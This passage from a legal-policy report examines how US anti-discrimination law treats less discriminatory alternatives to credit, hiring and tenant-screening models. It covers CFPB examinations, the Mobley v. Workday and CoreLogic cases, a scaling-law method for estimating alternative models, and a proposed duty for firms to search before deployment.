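Lenders were legally required to consider alternatives that served the same business purpose. Many interviewees said their firms took this to mean alternatives that performed equally well, a standard that modelling teams interpreted very strictly. A lawyer at one bank said, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." Some firms didn't look for another model, and justified a disparity by forecasting lost profit or by pointing out that the whole industry used the same inputs. Another firm compared the default rates its model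 predicted for each racial group with past rates, and was satisfied if the model did not widen the gap between groups. That check can catch a model that exaggerates the gap, but a firm satisfied with it would never look for an alternative like Model C.

Two advisers pointed out that a lender may be inconsistent, leaving a model running until its performance has fallen by 2.5% or 5% but refusing an alternative that is slightly less accurate from the start. The lender's usual tolerance is good evidence of what its business can withstand, and holding the lender to it prevents the firm from inventing a strict standard just for fair lending. But that tolerance shouldn't automatically become the limit for an alternative. The lender may accept a declining model because rebuilding it is expensive, not because the lost accuracy is harmless, and an alternative that starts out 5% worse will also decline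 with age.

The interviews suggest that supervision mattered more than lawsuits. Federal examiners could inspect a lender regularly without suspecting wrongdoing, whereas the EEOC mostly waits for complaints. One lawyer said the firm looked for alternatives more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because it feared litigation. But examiners never told lenders how much accuracy they should be willing to lose. Some firms used that freedom to try better ways of searching for alternatives, while others concentrated on writing memos to justify the model they already had. Several people said they would welcome a numerical limit from the CFPB.

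These accounts have limits as evidence. Black and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts and spoke to nobody from a small lender or a state regulator. Interviewees also had reasons to describe their firms' practices favourably. The interviews took place before the CFPB's 2026 rule changed the system they describe.

### What federal examiners found

CFPB examiners briefly went beyond asking lenders for paperwork and built alternative models themselves. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of credit card lenders whose scoring models contributed to disparities for Black and Hispanic applicants. The examiners used freely available software and kept each lender's type of model and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as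 well.

This evidence is useful because it comes from models that lenders were using, not from public datasets. But the CFPB did not name the lenders or publish how many models it examined, how far the disparities fell or what it counted as comparable accuracy. It called the alternatives "potential", and the lenders still had to check whether these models met their business needs. The findings support the view that many lenders could have reduced disparities, but they don't show how much accuracy or money the lenders would have lost by doing so.

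The examiners told the card lenders to write down the specific business need each model served, choose a benchmark for judging whether the model met it, and record how each alternative affected performance. They did not say how large a loss would be too large. A lender that has committed to a benchmark will find it harder to raise it when somebody proposes an alternative.

Examiners found that car lenders' models sometimes had more than a thousand inputs. The lenders kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, even if it might also predict a protected trait. The examiners told them to assess how their inputs related to creditworthiness and to consider less discriminatory alternatives.

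The CFPB no longer acts on findings like these, though its later change of policy doesn't alter what the examiners found in those models. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau told Congress that spring that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Its new rule then removed the effects test on which the instructions to lenders were based. Cooley reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has also dropped disparate impact from its guidance and postponed fair-lending examinations. Even if a court restores the effects test, the agencies could choose not to examine lenders for compliance.

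If examinations were the main reason lenders looked for alternatives, many will now put less effort into looking. State regulators can still put some pressure on them. The National Law Review describes a Massachusetts settlement with a student lender that had allegedly never tested its underwriting models for disparate impact. The state also objected to the lender's use of default rates at applicants' colleges, which allegedly led to worse results for some racial groups. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on how much accuracy the lender would have had to give up to use a less discriminatory model.

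## Who must find the alternative when the model is secret

A lender can use its own records to search for a less discriminatory model, but a rejected applicant usually has neither those records nor the lender's model. Yet under Title VII, and under HUD's rule for housing, the plaintiff has to prove that an alternative exists. New Jersey puts that burden on the defendant in housing cases.

As Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, *Robinson* required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and three other federal appeals courts had followed it by 1974. The Supreme Court placed the burden of finding an alternative on the plaintiff in *Albemarle*, in a passage that did not affect the result, and Congress also placed it on the plaintiff in 1991. But in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), a case about a strength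 test at a sausage plant, the Eighth Circuit still required the employer to show, as part of its burden, that other measures could not produce the same result.

In 2013, HUD gave the plaintiff the burden of proving that an alternative exists, so that neither side would have to prove a negative. A firm would struggle to prove that no better model exists anywhere, but it could much more easily prove that it had looked for one.

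### What a plaintiff needs and can get

To show that a model such as Model C exists, an applicant's expert would need the lender's records of past applicants, including who repaid. The expert would also need those applicants' race, the lender's approval cutoff and performance measure, and the running cost of each model. Lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants their race, so experts estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error. Proving the disparity requires only the lender's decisions and the applicants' race.

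Plaintiffs get such evidence through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and data from the other. Federal courts do not give trade secrets absolute protection. If the evidence is relevant and the request is proportionate, a judge can make a firm hand it over under a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it. For example, only the plaintiff's lawyers and approved experts might inspect a model, on a computer with no internet connection. A judge can also decide that the request goes too far.

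In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that a software company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. They asked for Workday's own bias tests and for data on people who had applied to its customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on 29 May 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not have to produce the applicant data because it had no legal right to obtain it from its customers on demand.

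Accounts of the ruling on the tests differ. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its audits. That would fit Mobley's argument, described in an earlier order in the case, the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), that privilege covers communications about data but not the facts themselves.

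A protective order would not have solved either problem. It can keep a trade secret from competitors, but it cannot override privilege or give a vendor control of records that belong to its customers. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers instead, but some employers replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this themselves. She ordered Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools. These include the annual counts by race and sex that the EEOC has proposed to end. Those counts cover employees and not rejected applicants, so an expert could not use them to build or test an alternative model.

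### When an employer "refuses"

Under Title VII, a plaintiff who relies on an alternative can win only if the employer also refuses to adopt it, but the statute does not define refusal. In *Allen*, one of the Chicago police cases, the Seventh Circuit read the provision as requiring the plaintiff to give the employer a chance to adopt the alternative.

The requirement that an employer refuse the alternative is awkward when the model is secret, because an applicant cannot propose a specific replacement before seeing any data. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant in 2027, her expert finds a better model in 2029, and the employer declines to use it. If the refusal begins in 2029, she might obtain an order changing the model but no back pay for 2027. A court could instead hold that an employer refuses an alternative when it keeps its model despite knowing of a better one, or when it could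 easily have learned of one. The first reading is consistent with the statute, while the second stretches the word "refuse" but would stop employers from benefiting by not looking for alternatives.

The outcome of a case could therefore depend on the firm's development records. Black and colleagues point out that if a firm built a less discriminatory model and rejected it, that model may be evidence that the firm knew of an alternative and refused it. A firm that never compared its models by race would have no such record. HUD's housing rule does not mention refusal, so a tenant or mortgage applicant would not have to show it.

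### Buying a model from somebody else

Many employers, landlords and lenders buy their models and have never seen how they work. A buyer might argue that it needed this model because it could afford no other, or that it cannot be expected to replace a model it is not allowed to inspect.

The price a vendor charges for a fairer version of its model is a real cost to the buyer, so a court that weighs operating costs should weigh this one too. But the vendor sets that price, and if courts accept it without question, the vendor can make its own alternative look unreasonable. For example, a vendor might spend $400,000 developing a fairer version for 200 customers, or $2,000 each, and charge every customer an extra $50,000 a year for it. Competing vendors' prices would be better evidence of what an alternative has to cost.

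Secrecy is a much weaker justification. A buyer can validate a secret score without the vendor's code, for example by comparing scores with repayment records. The vendor's assurances are a poor substitute for this validation. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the reputation of a test or its publisher cannot replace evidence of validity.

Secrecy helps the buyer more at the last step, where the plaintiff has the burden of proof. The buyer can point out that the plaintiff has not produced an alternative, without having to argue that secrecy is a business need. If a judge refused the plaintiff access to the model and then ruled that the plaintiff lacked evidence, the plaintiff would lose because the model was secret.

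Buyers and vendors can each hold the other responsible for a decision, as in a dispute about an apartment in Connecticut. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit describes how the property manager WinnResidential rejected Mikhail Arroyo, a disabled man, after the vendor CoreLogic reported a criminal record. WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind such findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic said WinnResidential made the decision.

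CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns employers not to assume that outsourcing their hiring also outsources their legal risk. It advises them to negotiate rights to their own scoring data and to the results of any bias tests before signing a contract. An employer that could have asked for those rights has less reason to complain later that it lacks them, though a small employer may have little bargaining power. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in effect since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. On that description, an employer could not escape liability by blaming the software, but it might still try to prove that the software predicts job performance.

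### Estimating a model nobody has built

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way round some of these obstacles for a plaintiff with little money, a small sample of data and no access to the firm's model. The plaintiff estimates whether a full-sized replacement model could exist, rather than training one.

The method measures performance by binary cross-entropy, a loss that grows when a model gives a low probability to what actually happened. It measures disparity as the gap between two groups' average scores. Plotting the lowest loss that models of a given size can achieve for each gap produces a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the firm's model lies on the curve, the firm cannot narrow the gap without worsening performance. If the model is well away from the curve, a less discriminatory model with equal performance should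 exist.

Tracing the curve directly would mean training many models as large as the firm's. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for how the curve moves as models and datasets grow, known as a scaling law:

lowest loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + *h*(gap)

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the number of training records, and *h* is a function with three more constants that sets the curve's shape. A bigger model or more data lowers the curve by the same amount at every gap.

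A plaintiff would use the formula in four steps:

1. Obtain test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of N and D for the firm's model.
2. Train small models with a penalty on the gap, vary the weight of the penalty, and plot the lowest loss at each gap.
3. Fit the seven constants to those results.
4. Put the firm's N and D into the formula and compare the firm's model with the predicted curve.

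Cen and colleagues say seven small models could be enough, because there are seven constants, though they recommend more. With only seven, the plaintiff would have no results left over to check the fit.

Suppose the plaintiff can train models with 10,000 adjustable values on 10,000 records, while the firm has a million of each. If C₂ is 1 and both exponents are 0.5, the two middle terms add up to 0.020 for the plaintiff and 0.002 for the firm, so the firm's curve is 0.018 lower.

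| Gap in average scores | Lowest loss, plaintiff's small models | Predicted lowest loss at the firm's size |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 0.318 | 0.300 |
| 8 points | 0.320 | 0.302 |
| 4 points | 0.326 | 0.308 |

If the firm's model has a gap of 12 points and a loss of 0.302, the formula predicts that another model could match its loss with a gap of 8 points. The plaintiff can make this prediction without training a large model or seeing the firm's model.

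However, the prediction is sensitive to small errors. If moving to the firm's size actually lowers the curve by 0.016, the lowest possible loss at a gap of 12 points is 0.302. The firm's model is then already on the curve, so the predicted alternative does not exist. Better small models would only strengthen the plaintiff's case, which is why Cen and colleagues call their method conservative, but an error in the extrapolation can favour either side.

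Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data, with 10,000 people and 20 inputs. The predicted curves matched the real ones well but not perfectly, and several sets of constants fitted the same results. The experiments varied model size but not the amount of data, so they did not test how the curve moves as records accumulate. A gap in average scores may also differ from the gap in approvals at the firm's cutoff.

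The small models are trained with a penalty that uses people's group membership, and the theory lets a model take that membership as an input. A defendant could also object that it may not lawfully use such a model, so the curve does not show what was available to it. The plaintiff would do better to trace the curve with models that never use race, even if the resulting curve is higher.

Cen and colleagues do not know whether courts would accept proof that an alternative exists without the alternative itself. Under Title VII, the employer could object that it cannot have refused a model nobody has built. Cen and colleagues suggest using the proof more modestly, to persuade a judge to order more discovery. The method suits that purpose well because it requires far less than the full model and gives the judge a reason to think further access would be worthwhile.

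### A duty to search before deployment

Black and colleagues would make the firm responsible for finding the alternative. A developer can check for disparities with little effort while building a model, whereas a plaintiff has to start years later with less information. Upstart's monitor needed nearly two years even with the company's cooperation.

Under this proposal, a firm whose model has a disparate impact would have to show, as part of its justification, that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. It would need procedures for recording or estimating applicants' race and sex, measuring disparities before and after deployment, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to write down why it stopped searching. A firm without these procedures would fail, and even a firm that had them could lose if its search was poor or the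 plaintiff found an alternative it had missed.

The 1991 Act makes the plaintiff demonstrate the alternative, which is the main obstacle to requiring firms to search for one. The word "necessity" makes such a duty appealing, because a firm can hardly call a model necessary if an equally accurate one with less disparate impact was easy to find. Black and colleagues can answer that the firm would have to prove only that it searched, as the Uniform Guidelines have asked employers to do since 1978. But a court that imposed this duty would be adding a requirement that Congress did not write into the employer's defence. A legislature could impose it more securely. Black and colleagues also hoped that the EEOC, HUD and the CFPB would adopt the duty, but all three have since moved in the opposite direction.

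Cost is the most common practical objection. Black and colleagues would ignore money already spent on a model the firm should not have deployed, and would expect the firm to make more effort when the disparity is larger. At the least, a firm should make any change that pays for itself. If extra data costs the hypothetical lender $30,000 a year but reduces the disparity and prevents ten defaults that would have lost it $60,000, the lender has no financial reason to refuse the data.

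Vendors can also spread the cost of searching for an alternative across their customers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so a $1 million search would cost each about $87. One search may not suit all of them, though, because employers configure the tools differently and hire for different jobs.

Critics also object that a search has no clear stopping point. "Reasonable" is a vague standard, and a firm might not learn that it had stopped too early until it lost a lawsuit. The stopping rule of Hays and colleagues covers only repeated retraining. Black and colleagues would judge a search partly by what other firms in the industry spend. This would expose a firm that does much less than its competitors, but it would set a low standard where hardly any firms search.

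At present, a firm has reason to avoid testing its model, or to test only through lawyers so that the results stay privileged. In *Mobley*, Workday kept its privilege even though a public fact sheet mentioned that it tests for bias. The duty would also help with this problem, because a firm that had to prove in court that its search was reasonable could not easily keep that search secret. Judges generally do not let a party rely on evidence while withholding it as privileged.

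### Choosing a model for its racial results

The most serious legal objection is that a firm discriminates by race when it picks a model because of its racial results. *Ricci* and the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion both lend support to this objection. If a lender compares 1,000 models and keeps the one with the smallest racial gap, a critic could say the lender has reached a racial target by trial and error.

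Black and colleagues reply that no individual decision depends on race, because every candidate model ignores race and the one the lender chooses uses the same inputs and cutoff for everyone. They contrast this with the college admissions programs that the Supreme Court struck down in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), where race could tip the decision on a particular applicant. They add that the Equal Protection Clause does not directly bind private firms. That is correct but offers limited reassurance, because Harvard is also private and lost under a statute that applies the same standard to universities receiving federal money.

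The timing of the choice gives them a better argument. In *Ricci*, the firefighters had already earned their scores when New Haven discarded the results. If the lender chooses Model C before it makes any decisions, the 800 white applicants whom Model A would have approved have no approvals to lose. *Ricci* also allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Withdrawing loans already approved under Model A would put the lender in much the same position as New Haven, but replacing Model A for future applicants is closer to designing a new test.

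Even with this distinction, a neutral rule can still be intentional discrimination if someone adopts it because it will harm a group. The hypothetical lender makes a fixed number of loans, so each additional Black borrower takes the place of a white one, and a judge might find it hard to tell whether the lender wanted to include one group or exclude the other. A lender could ease the problem by making more loans, but an employer with ten vacancies cannot hire more people.

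Courts have given the reply some support. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit upheld a race-neutral admissions policy at a selective public high school in Virginia, although officials had wanted a more diverse student body. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. A firm has a stronger legal position if it sets its accuracy standard in advance and picks the model with the least disparity among those that meet it than if it keeps retraining until the approval rates match.

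### How far the cases have got

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* went the furthest. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after an accident left him with a brain injury. A pending shoplifting charge, which Pennsylvania later withdrew, kept him out. Arroyo and the centre sued in 2018, alleging that CoreLogic's screening product had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. According to *Connecticut Fair Housing Center et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Cohen Milstein, the trial judge found in 2020 that the plaintiffs' statistics were strong enough for a trial. In 2023, after a ten-day trial, the judge ruled for CoreLogic on the housing claims.

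The Second Circuit affirmed that result in February 2026. It held that a screening company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act, but that CoreLogic had not caused this rejection. WinnResidential had chosen which offences counted and how far back to look, and it made the final decision. Arroyo therefore lost at the first step, so the court did not reach business necessity or alternatives. It also held that spending money to oppose CoreLogic's product did not give the housing centre standing to sue. That matters for secret models, because an organisation is more likely than a rejected tenant to be able to pay for an expert.

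The ruling may not protect a vendor whose model has more influence over the decision. CoreLogic's product filtered records by criteria that the landlord set. The Second Circuit recognised that the supplier of a biased report can be responsible when the decision-maker acts as a mere conduit. A landlord who rejects everyone below a secret score is closer to a mere conduit than WinnResidential was.

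*Louis v. SafeRent* concerned a score of that kind. In 2022 two Black women in Massachusetts who paid rent with housing vouchers sued SafeRent, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. They alleged that its score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which guaranteed part of the rent. If the rent is $1,500 a month and a voucher covers $1,100, a tenant who misses a payment costs the landlord $400 rather than $1,500. The tenants could suggest an improvement without seeing the model because they knew a relevant fact that it allegedly left out.

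A federal judge let the housing claims against SafeRent proceed in 2023. The company settled the next year for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders, as Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) report in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*. The court never had to decide whether a score that accounted for vouchers was an alternative SafeRent should have adopted.

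*Mobley* is still pending. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants over forty pursue their age claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. HR Dive reports that she later rejected Workday's argument that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age statute. In July 2026 she refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

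In November, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject proposed nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the discovery data did not include it. Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that used the disputed features as from nearly 500 that did not. If that is right, the plaintiffs may have trouble proving that the software caused the disparity. But applicants' accounts cannot replace the employers' records, which Workday did not have to produce.

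Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The age claims are unlikely to settle the question of alternatives even if they reach trial. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that an employer can defend an age disparity by showing it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful method existed. The race and sex claims under Title VII could raise the question of alternatives.

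In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest over its untested models. Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million and to adopt written policies and testing. These terms resemble the duty that Black and colleagues propose, but they bind only Earnest.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a predictive model met the business-necessity standard, or whether a defendant had to adopt a less discriminatory model. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and agency records up to May 2025 and identified 15 actions over algorithmic discrimination, including *CoreLogic*, *SafeRent* and *Mobley*. Several had settled and others were pending. They caution that scattered court and agency records make a complete list impossible. In one of the pending cases, *Huskey v. State Farm*, homeowners ask whether the insurer could process claims by an equally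 valid method with less effect on Black customers. Another of the actions, New York's investigation of the Apple Card, found no unlawful discrimination, so the regulator had no need to consider an alternative.
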